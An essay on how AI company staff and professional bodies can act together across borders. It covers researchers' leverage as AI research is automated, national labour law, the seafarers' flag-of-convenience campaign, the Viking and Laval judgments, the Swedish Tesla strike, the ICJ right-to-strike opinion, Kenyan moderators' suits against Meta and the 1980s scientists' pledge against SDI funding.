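# How AI developers' staff and professional bodies act together across borders

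## Who can act together, and what gives them leverage

Collective action means two or more people acting together to put pressure on an employer, an institution or a government. In the AI industry, engineers, researchers, safety staff and auditors have signed open letters, boycotted institutions, formed unions, refused work and told outsiders what they knew. Most of these efforts concern frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models. These companies hire in several countries and sell in many more, so people who object to a decision often work far from those who made it.

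A researcher at Google DeepMind in London might object to Google's work for the Israeli government. Google, based in California, and Amazon jointly signed a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with that government in 2021. British law governs the researcher's employment, American executives control the contract, and the harm she fears would fall on people in Gaza. She may never have worked on the product. The journalist Garrison Lovely's May 2026 essay, *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, quotes a DeepMind worker who told the Guardian that many colleagues struggled with what they saw as their complicity in the war in Gaza.

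### Whom each group speaks for

Employees can organise most quickly by forming an informal staff group, which may be no more than a mailing list and a signed letter. The group speaks only for the people who signed. Its members can petition managers, and can talk to journalists as far as their duty of confidence allows, but the employer need not reply. Informal groups are the usual form in Silicon Valley, where white-collar staff have largely stayed apart from organised labour, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026). The Tech Workers Coalition, a standing group, campaigns for better conditions and for a say in how technology affects the public. Such groups can easily draw members from several companies. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports that more than 1,300 employees, from every US frontier AI company, signed a single letter in 2026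 on slowing the automation of AI development.

A trade union speaks for its members and, once it is recognised, for everyone in a defined group of staff. Recognition means the employer accepts that the union bargains for that group; the employer may grant it freely, or a public authority may order it. A union can also call a strike under rules that protect strikers from some of the legal consequences. A dispute like the London researcher's is difficult for a union because British law can compel bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, and an employer may refuse to discuss its customers at all. Google DeepMind's British staff nevertheless voted to unionise in 2026, the first staff at a frontier AI company to do so.

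Professional bodies, such as the IEEE for engineers or the Association for Computing Machinery, bring together people in one occupation, including managers and professors. They set standards for members, run journals and conferences, and can censure or expel members who break their codes. They do not normally bargain with employers. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so an expelled member can keep doing the same job. Antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition, also limits how far these bodies can organise members to refuse business.

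Campaign groups, legal-aid organisations and research institutes outside the companies are non-governmental organisations, or NGOs. An NGO speaks for its own supporters and has no mandate from the companies' staff. It cannot call a strike, but it can publish, pay for lawyers and work in the country where the harm occurs, and no employer can dismiss it. It may depend on a company's goodwill for information. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to tell readers about the removal.

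### Three kinds of pressure

Staff can withhold their labour, or credibly threaten to. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Staff can also stop short of a walkout by holding a research strike, in which they decline work that would significantly improve a model but continue their other duties.

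People who do not work for an organisation can withhold cooperation or recognition from it. They usually do this through a boycott, an organised refusal to deal with a company, university, conference or society until it changes its conduct. In 2018 thousands of machine-learning researchers pledged not to write for, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that planned to charge its readers. The publisher still launched it the next year.

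The last kind of pressure is releasing information. A whistleblower is a worker who discloses wrongdoing or danger to a manager, an authority or the public. In 2024 whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, to investigate OpenAI over agreements that they said unlawfully discouraged staff from going to the authorities. Unlike a strike or boycott, whistleblowing may take only one person with a document.

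### Why one refusal rarely changes a decision

An employee who refuses a task hurts their own pay and prospects, and the manager gives the task to someone else. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a January 2025 essay by a venture capitalist, concedes this while arguing that AI staff are very powerful. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and executives control those budgets. Perhaps no single employee could stop a release. Some people have resigned after finding that they could not change their company's direction, and others, often with similar ideas, take their place.

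Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 looks like an exception. He left with a public post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report by Ghaffary, names his departure as a driver of that month's alarm about AI. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were urging a slower pace. The loss of one person's labour can hardly explain that. The publicity might explain it, though the letter with 1,300 signatures had already made such a response more likely, and the companies had their own reasons.

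In the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, staff had almost every advantage that an employee who refuses alone lacks. Nearly all of them took part, and the board had no second team that could run the company's models. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to anyone who left, so those who signed the threat to leave risked little. If any of these conditions had been missing, the outcome would have been much less certain.

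Rivals more often weaken a refusal by taking the work, unless what they offer is worse. After staff protests, Google let Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, lapse in 2019, and Palantir took it over. In 2026 the refusal came from a whole company, when Anthropic would not sign a Pentagon agreement without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Lovely recounts that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and four others then accepted terms that allowed "any lawful use". Yet officials came to depend on Anthropic more than before, because its unreleased Mythos model had hacking abilities they wanted, and both sides were reportedly looking for a settlement.

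The leading AI developers have few substitutes. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions a leading model requires, and judges that three of them have little to show for it. A joint refusal by staff at so few employers is at least imaginable, and some organisers propose conditional pledges, which bind only if a stated number of others make them too.

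Chinese companies would still be outside such a pact. It is not clear that they would overtake American companies, because they learn from the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already proved. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts them six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. However, the estimate concerns limits on computing power and delayed releases, and if a strike hit only one American company, Chinese companies could still learn plenty from its American rivals.

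### The case that AI researchers have unusual power

A Brookings essay attributes AI researchers' leverage to supply and demand. Thousands or tens of thousands of people could fill most roles at an ordinary software company, but an AI technologist once said that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown, but there are still few people who can extend what a model does, and a company cannot quickly recruit more because the training takes years. Standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. People who leave can also start a competitor, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic, so an employer facing a threat to quit risks more than a vacancy.

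One remark by an unnamed technologist is weak evidence for a headcount. Pay is better evidence. By May 2026 Lovely was writing of billion-dollar packages, and companies do not offer that much to people they can easily replace. But high pay also gives these people a great deal to lose, and Lovely notes that technology companies have long used generous pay and benefits to keep unions out.

Staff who can influence one decision can't necessarily influence others. Lovely thinks staff have a lot of influence over whether their employer signs a military contract, but does not expect them to turn it away from its main aim of building systems that can replace human workers, including the staff themselves. The two essays disagree about the future. Brookings expects the researchers' power to grow as the technology becomes more powerful, while Lovely expects it to end when the technology can do their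 job.

### What automated research would do to that power

Lovely argues that companies put up with costly researchers who have opinions because nothing else can do their work. By this reasoning, once an AI system can do AI research unaided, a company can buy chips instead of employing them, and a threat to stop work loses its force. Some in the industry spoke of reaching that point in 2026, but Lovely thought it would take longer.

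An equation in a paper on a related question makes the mechanism exact. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI that improves AI could set off runaway progress. They suppose an AI that can perfectly replace a human researcher and write the total thinking available for research as

L = H + AK/c

where H is human labour, A the quality of the company's algorithms, K the computing power available to run the AI, and c the amount that one artificial researcher uses. AK/c is then the number of artificial researchers. A complete strike sets H to zero. Before such an AI exists, L falls to zero too and research stops. Afterwards the company loses only the human term, which matters less and less as the other one grows.

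In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included a prototype index of research automation. The index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human does. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and no area had reached AL5. Anthropic drew these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. It warned that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The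 speed of the change over six months probably deserves more weight than the exact percentage.

Every task that Claude leads still has a human supervisor, so the 26% figure does not mean that Anthropic could manage without a quarter of its researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a ladder of work that starts with carrying out a specified task, moves up to designing an approach, and ends with deciding which problems deserve attention, which the most senior staff do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, endorsed much of METR's assessment in November. His summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

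For a while, then, automation may give the remaining staff more leverage. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites METR's findings that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, but if it is even roughly right, the company loses far more than one unaided person's output when a senior researcher stops work. Colleagues can use the same tools to cover for her, however, so she keeps this leverage only while they stop work too.

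Researchers' leverage could disappear before any of them lose their jobs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automation from automatability, the point at which AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost. Companies might keep employing people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. But automatability matters more for bargaining, because an employer that could replace its strikers has little reason to give in to them.

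### Computing power, data and staff

Some sceptics doubt that staff were ever the main constraint. They think progress is limited mainly by computing power and data, both of which the company owns. Cunningham and colleagues lend this view some support by listing high-quality data and computing power for experiments, training and running models among the possible bottlenecks. They also observe that better algorithms have historically depended on ever larger computers. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, attributes the year's steep improvement in its models mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

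METR found that benchmark scores at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to The Indian Express, METR attributed most of the gain to AI, with human researchers still in control of the process. Having the money for chips also doesn't guarantee a working team. Meta is one of the five companies that can afford a leading model but has never produced one, which Second Thoughts attributes to dysfunction and turnover among its leaders.

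Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate directly how well computing power can stand in for researchers. They describe research effort F with a formula that economists commonly use for two inputs:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is computing power for research, L is labour, γ sets their relative weight, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one replaces the other. The effect of a strike depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If it is above 1, the formula gives some output even with no staff, but if it is below 1, output falls to zero as the number of staff does, however many chips the company owns.

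Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. They measured how each company's ratio of computing power to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The basic version gave σ = 2.58, meaning that chips could replace people fairly easily. A second version assumed that research needs experiments close to the size of the newest models, which grow more expensive every year. It gave σ = −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, meaning that neither input is of much use without the other.

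The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, from one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. Their figures also describe budgets adjusted over years, while a strike lasts days or weeks. A laboratory has more trouble reorganising in that time, which favours the strikers in the short run. If the second version is closer to the truth, the sceptics are right that computing power limits progress but wrong that the staff are dispensable.

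### Labour law stops at the border

How much of this leverage people can lawfully use depends on where they work, because labour law is national. US federal law protects concerted activity, which means employees acting together over their working conditions, even without a union. British law gives strikers its main protection against dismissal when a union has called the strike after a ballot and the dispute is with their own employer over a subject listed in the law, such as terms of employment. A dispute over what a customer does with the product does not clearly qualify under either law. Countries also differ on secondary action, a strike or boycott aimed at an employer outside the original dispute. Swedish law broadly allows it, while British law has withdrawn protection from nearly all of it.

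Legal protection for a research strike can differ sharply between countries. In Britain, a union can ballot its members for action short of a strike. If the dispute qualifies, members who then refuse certain duties keep their protection against dismissal, though the employer may cut their pay. In the United States, staff who stay at work but choose which tasks to do are generally on a partial strike, which the law does not protect. If two Google researchers, one in London and one in California, refused the same work over the same grievance, the company might be free to dismiss only the Californian.

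## The seafarers' campaign and the law on strikes across borders

Seafarers faced the limits of national labour law long before AI researchers did. The Eternity C, a cargo ship that Houthi forces sank in the Red Sea in July 2025, had a Greek operator, a Liberian flag and Filipinos in its crew. A ship's flag determines most of the labour law that applies on board, and the owner chooses the flag. The Nautilus Federation's *How the ITF's FOC campaign supports seafarers* (2026) lists lax rules, low taxes and minimal labour standards as the usual attractions of a foreign register.

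Unions use the term "flag of convenience" for the flag of a country other than the one where a ship's real owner is. The London-based International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which brings together more than 730 transport unions, has campaigned against the practice since 1948, according to Marine Link. The ITF's *Seafarers' Bulletin* (2026) counts a record 48 countries whose registers the federation treats as flags of convenience. The ITF estimates that about 30% of the world's 100,000 merchant ships fly one of these flags.

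### From a complaint to a signed agreement

A case usually starts with a message to the ITF from someone on board, perhaps because wages are two months late or the food has run out. Seafarers can write in confidence. The federation has more than 130 inspectors and other contacts in 109 ports, and one of them goes to the ship when it docks. Inspectors generally come from a local union, and the one who started in Gothenburg in 2025 used to work there as a docker. According to the ITF, an inspector has a legal right to board a ship that has an ITF agreement and check that the owner is keeping to it. Otherwise the inspector generally needs the captain's permission.

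The inspector then asks the owner to pay the missing wages and, if there is no agreement, to sign one. If the owner refuses, the dockers may decline to unload the ship until the owner signs, even though they belong to a different union from the crew and usually live in a different country. They can do this safely only where national law allows sympathy action, so an owner faces a greater risk of a boycott in Gothenburg than in Southampton. Many complaints probably end before this point because the owner knows what could follow. In 2025 the inspectors made 10,668 visits, found problems on 8,403 of them and recovered $60.9 million in unpaid wages.

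The signed agreement legally binds the owner and sets pay and conditions for the whole crew, whatever their nationality. At the end of 2025 there were 15,985 agreements covering 412,350 seafarers. In 2022 about 92% of the agreements were for ships under flags of convenience. If that share still holds and each agreement covers one ship, the campaign has reached roughly half of its target fleet.

Much of the bargaining now takes place in the International Bargaining Forum, where the ITF and its member unions negotiate with nearly 500 maritime employers over a single agreement for more than 11,000 ships. In June 2025 they agreed on a pay rise of 5% over two years. A common rate makes it easier for an owner to sign, since many of its competitors will be paying the same.

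The agreements also give seafarers a right that some AI staff would like. When the forum designates a stretch of water as a warlike operations area, a seafarer under an ITF agreement may refuse to sail there without penalty, and the employer must pay for the journey home. Those who do sail get double basic pay. In July 2025 the ITF asked for this status for the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf of Oman and Israeli ports. The right protects seafarers from danger to themselves, while an AI researcher who objects to a military customer is usually worried about danger to somebody else. AI staff and their employers could still agree in advance on a list of work that any employee may decline.

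The campaign has not ended flags of convenience, and the list of registers is still growing. In 2025 owners abandoned a record 409 ships, leaving 4,595 seafarers on board without pay or a way home, and 337 of them flew flags of convenience. The United Arab Emirates, which has no independent unions, had 54 of the cases. Some owners have also found a cheaper way to show that they have a union agreement. The ITF accuses a body called the International Seafarers' Union of working with Lanibra, a for-profit firm run by the same people, to sell cut-rate agreements to shipping companies.

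### Would it work on an AI company?

The dockers' power comes mainly from geography, because a ship has to come into port to earn anything and its owner cannot move the quay. AI research is not tied to one place in this way. If staff in London refuse a task, a manager can give it to a team in California the same afternoon, and the company may not have to tell the London staff. Training a large model is harder to move, because it takes place in data centres that need a great deal of electricity, cooling and maintenance. The closest match to a docker may therefore be a data-centre electrician, who has no say in what the model is for. Even then, a company that rents computing power at several sites could move some of the work.

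Delay also harms companies in both industries. A large ship can cost its operator tens of thousands of dollars for each idle day, and an AI company that loses a month may lose its lead over its rivals. But a shipowner can often end the delay for less than the cost of a week in port, by paying twenty people their back wages and signing a standard wage agreement. Staff who want an AI company to drop a government contract or slow its research are asking it to give up far more, so the company would put up with a longer stoppage before agreeing.

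The dockers are also independent of the shipowner, who does not employ them and cannot dismiss them. They have their own reason to help, because ITF agreements reserve for dockers some cargo work that owners would otherwise give to the crew. The people who supply AI companies are rarely so secure. Cloud providers often own shares in the companies they serve, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, and data-labelling firms may depend on one or two customers. American law also forbids unions to organise most secondary boycotts like this, which rules out the simplest version of the seafarers' method in the country where most frontier AI companies are based.

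### Viking and Laval

In Europe, the law on cross-border pressure rests largely on two judgments from December 2007, one of which grew out of the ITF's campaign. Viking Line, a Finnish company, ran a ferry called the Rosella between Helsinki and Tallinn with a crew on Finnish wages, while Estonian competitors paid less. In 2003 the company decided to put the ship under the Estonian flag because, according to Jozwiak in *International Transport Workers' Federation v. Viking Line ABP*, an Estonian crew would cost less.

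The Finnish Seamen's Union threatened to strike. The ITF wrote to its member unions and asked them not to negotiate with Viking Line, so that the company could not avoid the Finnish union by making a deal with an Estonian one. Under ITF policy, only unions in the real owner's country could negotiate for the crew, and the Rosella's owner would still be Finnish. Estonia joined the European Union in May 2004, and EU companies have the right to establish themselves in any member state. Viking Line sued that summer in London, where the ITF has its office, and the Court of Appeal referred the questions of EU law to the European Court of Justice.

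In *International Transport Workers' Federation and Finnish Seamen's Union* (2007), the European Court of Justice recognised the right to strike as a fundamental right in EU law. It also held that a company can rely on its freedom of establishment against a union, just as it can against a government. A strike that makes moving to another member state less attractive to a company restricts that freedom, and the union has to justify the restriction.

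To do so, the union must pass a proportionality test. It needs a legitimate aim, and protecting workers is one only if their jobs or conditions are under serious threat. The action must be suited to that aim and go no further than necessary, so a court will ask whether the union had milder means available and tried them first. If Viking Line had given a binding promise that nobody would lose a job or take a pay cut, the Finnish strike would have been hard to defend. The judges were more sceptical of the ITF's policy, because the federation would support a member union against a change of flag whether or not the change harmed anyone. They left the final decision on the facts to the English courts, but the parties settled in 2008, so no court ruled on whether the Finnish union had passed the test.

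The other case came a week later. *Laval un Partneri Ltd v Svenska Byggnadsarbetareförbundet and Others*, a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, describes how it began. Laval, a Latvian building company, had sent workers from Latvia to renovate and extend a school in Vaxholm, near Stockholm. The Swedish builders' union wanted Laval to sign the Swedish collective agreement and negotiate pay on Swedish terms. When the talks failed, the union blockaded the site, and the electricians' union stopped work there in sympathy. The Latvian workers went home, and Laval's Swedish subsidiary went bankrupt.

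An EU directive covers posted workers, whose employer sends them temporarily to another member state. At the time, the directive entitled them to the host country's minimum rates of pay. Sweden had no legal minimum wage, because unions and employers settled pay between them, often site by site. The Court held that a union could not use a blockade to force a foreign company into open-ended pay talks, or to demand terms beyond the directive's guaranteed minimum. Brightmine's *EU: ECJ sets limits on industrial action rights* predicted effects throughout the Nordic countries, which all relied on this kind of bargaining. In 2018 the EU changed the directive so that the host country's full pay rules apply to posted workers, which removed part of the problem.

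The judgments also changed what a union risks by striking. The Swedish unions' blockade was lawful under Swedish law when it began, but in 2009 the Swedish Labour Court ordered them to pay Laval 550,000 kronor in damages and most of its legal costs. The unions could afford this, but British pilots faced a much larger claim in 2008, when they voted to strike over British Airways' plans for a subsidiary flying from other EU countries. The airline replied that the strike would breach EU law under *Viking* and that it would claim unlimited damages. The pilots' union called the strike off. The International Labour Organization's committee of legal experts later criticised the situation because a union facing possible bankruptcy cannot really use its right to strike.

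Unions foresaw this danger. In May 2007, after an adviser to the Court published an opinion on the case, David Cockroft, then the ITF's general secretary, warned that parts of the opinion might encourage companies to escape workers' rights through "cross border hopscotch", according to Scoop's *'Viking' case at European Court of Justice*. Critics have since focused on the uncertainty. A union has to guess before a strike whether judges will find it necessary, and it finds out after the damage is done, while the company takes no similar risk when it moves a ship.

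The judgments had defenders, especially in countries that had just joined the EU. According to Brightmine's *Sweden/EU: ECJ case challenges Swedish system* (2007), Latvia and other new members saw the Vaxholm blockade as protectionism against cheaper competitors. The Latvian builders had come to earn more than they could at home, and they lost that work because of the blockade. This is a serious argument for limiting what the Swedish union could demand, but a much weaker one for damages big enough to bankrupt a union, because such damages would also deter justified strikes.

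For AI staff in an EU office, the test would matter most if a company moved their work to another member state. A union in Paris that struck to stop a research team moving to Dublin would have to show that jobs or conditions were under threat. A strike over what a customer does with a model might not restrict anyone's freedom of movement, in which case *Viking* would not apply. But if the strikers tried to block a service the company sold across a border, they would need a justification, and protecting people in a distant war would not count as protecting workers. They would probably have to rely on another public interest, such as human rights, for which existing precedent offers only limited support.

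### Nordic sympathy strikes and Tesla

In Sweden, a union that has signed a collective agreement normally may not strike, but it may still stop work to support another union's lawful strike. The industrial action against Tesla tested this system on a wealthy American technology company.

Mechanics at Tesla's Swedish subsidiary walked out on 27 October 2023 after the company refused to sign a collective agreement with IF Metall, the metalworkers' union. Social Europe's *Tesla outlasted the world's strongest union movement* counts about 40 strikers at the start and 80 at the peak, and reports that about 40% of the union's members at the company never joined. The Next Web's *Tesla ended Sweden's longest strike by buying out every last striker* counts about 120 at the start.

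The support for them was much bigger. The New Republic's *Elon Musk vs. Sweden's Working Class* describes its first weeks. About 470 mechanics at other firms stopped servicing Teslas. Dockers refused to unload the cars at four ports and threatened to do the same at every port in Sweden. Electricians, cleaners and postal workers announced that they would also stop serving the company. Eventually, 14 unions from four countries took part and gave about 100 notices of industrial action.

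Tesla found a way round most of these actions. When dockers blocked car carriers in all the Nordic ports, the company brought its cars in by lorry and passenger ferry. When workers at a Swedish factory stopped making one of its safety components, it had the part made abroad. It replaced the striking mechanics with its own staff from at least 14 European countries, using the same directive on posted workers that had limited the Swedish unions in *Laval*. It also sued the postal company, the transport agency and the electricity network operators, and lost every case except one that is still before the Supreme Court, but these defeats did not force it to negotiate.

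In the spring of 2026 IF Metall tried what Swedish newspapers called a yo-yo strike, sending mechanics back to work so that it could call them out again. Some members had objected at a meeting. One of their fears, Edlund explains in *Metall trappar ner Tesla-strejken*, was that Tesla would send them abroad, because their contracts allowed the company to move staff between countries. Tesla instead offered them money to leave. The buyouts sped up after the yo-yo strike, according to Dagens Arbete's *Simon Petersson om den kritiserade jojo-strejken* (2026). In that article, the union's chief negotiator says the risk was known but the union had to escalate.

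By August about 80 strikers had accepted severance deals with confidentiality clauses. IF Metall called off all its action from 19 August 2026, after 1,027 days, without Tesla having signed anything. IndustriALL's *IF Metall ends industrial action against Tesla after almost three years* reproduces the union's statement that it had no members left at the company, so its action could have no further effect. Rzeczpospolita's *Tesla zdławiła strajk w Szwecji niespotykanymi tam od 100 lat metodami* reports that Tesla's Swedish representative welcomed the end of the dispute and maintained that the company already provides standard Swedish conditions.

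Social Europe concludes that norms without law are not enough. Swedish law does not oblige employers to sign collective agreements, and the system works because nearly all choose to. It argues that a company of Tesla's size would have been negotiating within weeks if it had depended on Swedish production. That seems right, but the buyouts are more worrying for anyone who wants to organise AI staff. Sympathy action exists to support a strike, so Tesla could end all of it by paying 80 people to leave. A frontier AI company can afford far more per person. It would lose scarce skills, which Tesla did not, but it might buy out only the organisers. The seafarers are better protected, because if an owner pays off one crew, the next crew can still complain at the next port.

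### The World Court on the right to strike

An international right to strike might fill some of these gaps. The nearest thing to one is the 1948 Convention No. 87 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions jointly set labour standards. The convention protects freedom of association but does not mention strikes. ILO supervisory bodies long interpreted it as including a right to strike, but employers' refusal to accept this interpretation led to a deadlock from 2012. In November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body asked the International Court of Justice to settle the matter.

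The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (21 May 2026) concludes, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike. The judges started from the text, which entitles workers' organisations to organise their "activities". They thought that the ordinary meaning of the word included strikes and that nothing in the convention excluded them. Other treaties that bind most of the same countries supported this reading. So did the practice of a significant majority of governments and the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, to which the Court was willing to give "great weight". The records of the original negotiations were inconclusive. The Court's European evidence included *Viking* and *Laval* because both had recognised the right to strike as fundamental, although unions remember them mainly as defeats.

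Employers had argued that the convention was deliberately silent and that each country should decide for itself. In *'Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards'*, the labour lawyers Novitz and Hendy (2026) were surprised only that the vote was not unanimous. In *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, Pradhan (2026) accepts the conclusion but criticises the Court's method of interpretation and its treatment of what states had consented to.

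The opinion helps AI staff less than the headline suggests. It is not legally binding, although the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026) quotes a labour law expert who expects it to help workers in court. The judges also declined to address the scope of the right or the conditions on using it, so it remains open whether the right covers sympathy strikes or strikes over a company's customers. The "great weight" passage may help with sympathy strikes, since the ILO's experts have long held that workers should be able to support another lawful strike. Although 158 countries have ratified the convention, Mondaq's *International Court Of Justice Recognizes The Right To Strike* (2026) points out that the United States, China and India have not. Most people who train frontier models work in the United States or China. Britain has ratified the convention,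 so unions there can at least cite the opinion when they argue for wider rights.

The ILO's Governing Body was due to discuss what to do about the opinion at its November 2026 session, according to UN News (2026). In the meantime, unions can cite the opinion to national courts and parliaments, which would have to make any change to the rules on strikes.

### Content moderators and the Kenyan cases

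The AI industry's nearest equivalent to the seafarers' campaign comes from some of its worst-paid workers. Content moderators look at violent and sexual material so that platforms can remove it, and many have also labelled such material to train AI systems. The companies that rely on this work seldom employ moderators directly and instead use contractors. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators in Kenya whose work served Meta, TikTok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. One contractor, Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, moderated Facebook for much of Africa between 2019 and 2023.

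In April 2025 unions of moderators from several countries met in Nairobi and founded the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, with support from UNI Global Union, a Swiss-based federation of service-sector unions. The alliance wants technology companies to take responsibility for pay, mental health care and the freedom to organise throughout their supply chains, much as the ITF holds a ship's real owner responsible whatever flag the ship flies. But the alliance has no equivalent of the dockers, an independent group between Meta and its users that could stop work in sympathy. If moderators in Nairobi stop work, Meta can send the material to another contractor. It has already moved Facebook moderation from Sama to a company called Majorel, and some of the work later went to Ghana. An alliance across countries might eventually make such moves less useful, if the next group of moderators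 also belonged to it.

So far the moderators have put more pressure on Meta by suing than by withholding work. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook for Sama in Nairobi, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. He alleged poor conditions and irregular pay, and said that Sama had dismissed him for trying to form a union. About 185 other moderators brought a second case in March 2023 after Sama laid them off. They alleged that Majorel had refused to hire them because they were on a blacklist. They want $1.6 billion in compensation for low pay and damage to their mental health.

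Foxglove, a legal NGO in London, has supported the moderators, and the Kenyan lawyer Mercy Mutemi has represented them. A union of unemployed moderators could hardly have paid for this work. In a related case, the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan NGO that litigates over the constitution, is itself suing Meta, an American company, in a Kenyan court over harm in Ethiopia. Its fellow plaintiffs are two Ethiopians who allege that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. One Ethiopian's father, a chemistry professor, was killed by gunmen after Facebook posts named him as a Tigrayan. The case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the Kenyan government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

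Meta's main defence was that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it did no business in the country and had never employed the moderators. The labour court rejected this in April 2023, and settlement talks failed that October. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal agreed with the labour court that Meta could face trial over both the conditions and the dismissals. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that the same judges refused to keep in force an order that would have suspended the dismissals and made the companies go on paying the moderators. The moderators therefore had no wages from the job while they sued.

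Progress since then has been slow. Rulings due in February 2026 did not come, and one petitioner complained in allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry* (2026) that the delay was making the psychological harm worse. A ruling in April went in the moderators' favour, but the only order allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators* reports is that a Meta director must appear for cross-examination about her written evidence. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports that the case was in court again on 19 October and that the claims now include human trafficking and union-busting. Meta still denies that it employed the moderators. Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support.

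The moderators' clearest gain is the ruling on jurisdiction. A technology company can no longer assume that hiring through a contractor keeps it out of Kenyan courts, and lawyers in other countries can cite the reasoning. But after more than four years, no court has awarded the moderators compensation, and Meta has not recognised a union or agreed to bargain with one.

The litigation has not made the jobs more secure either. In April 2026 Meta ended another large contract with Sama, which had continued to label data for Meta's AI after it stopped doing moderation. The Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reported that 1,108 people in Nairobi were losing their jobs.

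## Refusal and expulsion by professions: missile defence research and Soviet psychiatry

Professionals have also acted together on behalf of other people, as AI staff do when they object to a military customer. In the mid-1980s, thousands of scientists refused American government money for missile defence research. Western psychiatrists spent much of the 1970s and 1980s trying to stop Soviet doctors from declaring dissidents insane, and threatened to expel the Soviet psychiatric society from the profession's world association.

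### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, aimed to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons based in space. In the spring of 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of SDI began recruiting university researchers. It received about 3,000 inquiries and described the academic response as overwhelming.

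Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started petitions against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and later merged them into one pledge. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, the signatories call SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promise "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that even one researcher's grant would lend a university's name to the programme, when officials wanted prestigious institutions involved to help win money from Congress. The organisers therefore hoped to influence Congress and the public even if the programme could still recruit enough scientists.

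By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physicists at Illinois had signed, according to Physics Today. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Steven Weinberg and Philip Anderson. At the 20 top-ranked physics departments, 57% of the faculty had signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Kogut, one of the organisers, later put the total at nearly 7,000 in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*.

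Most professors gave up relatively little by signing, because they kept their salaries and could apply for grants elsewhere. Staff at government and industrial laboratories had little control over their funding, and for some of them a pledge would have meant promising to resign. About a dozen scientists, including Anderson, sponsored a milder letter for these laboratories, which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research and did not require signers to refuse anything. Employees of a frontier AI company are in much the same position as the laboratory staff.

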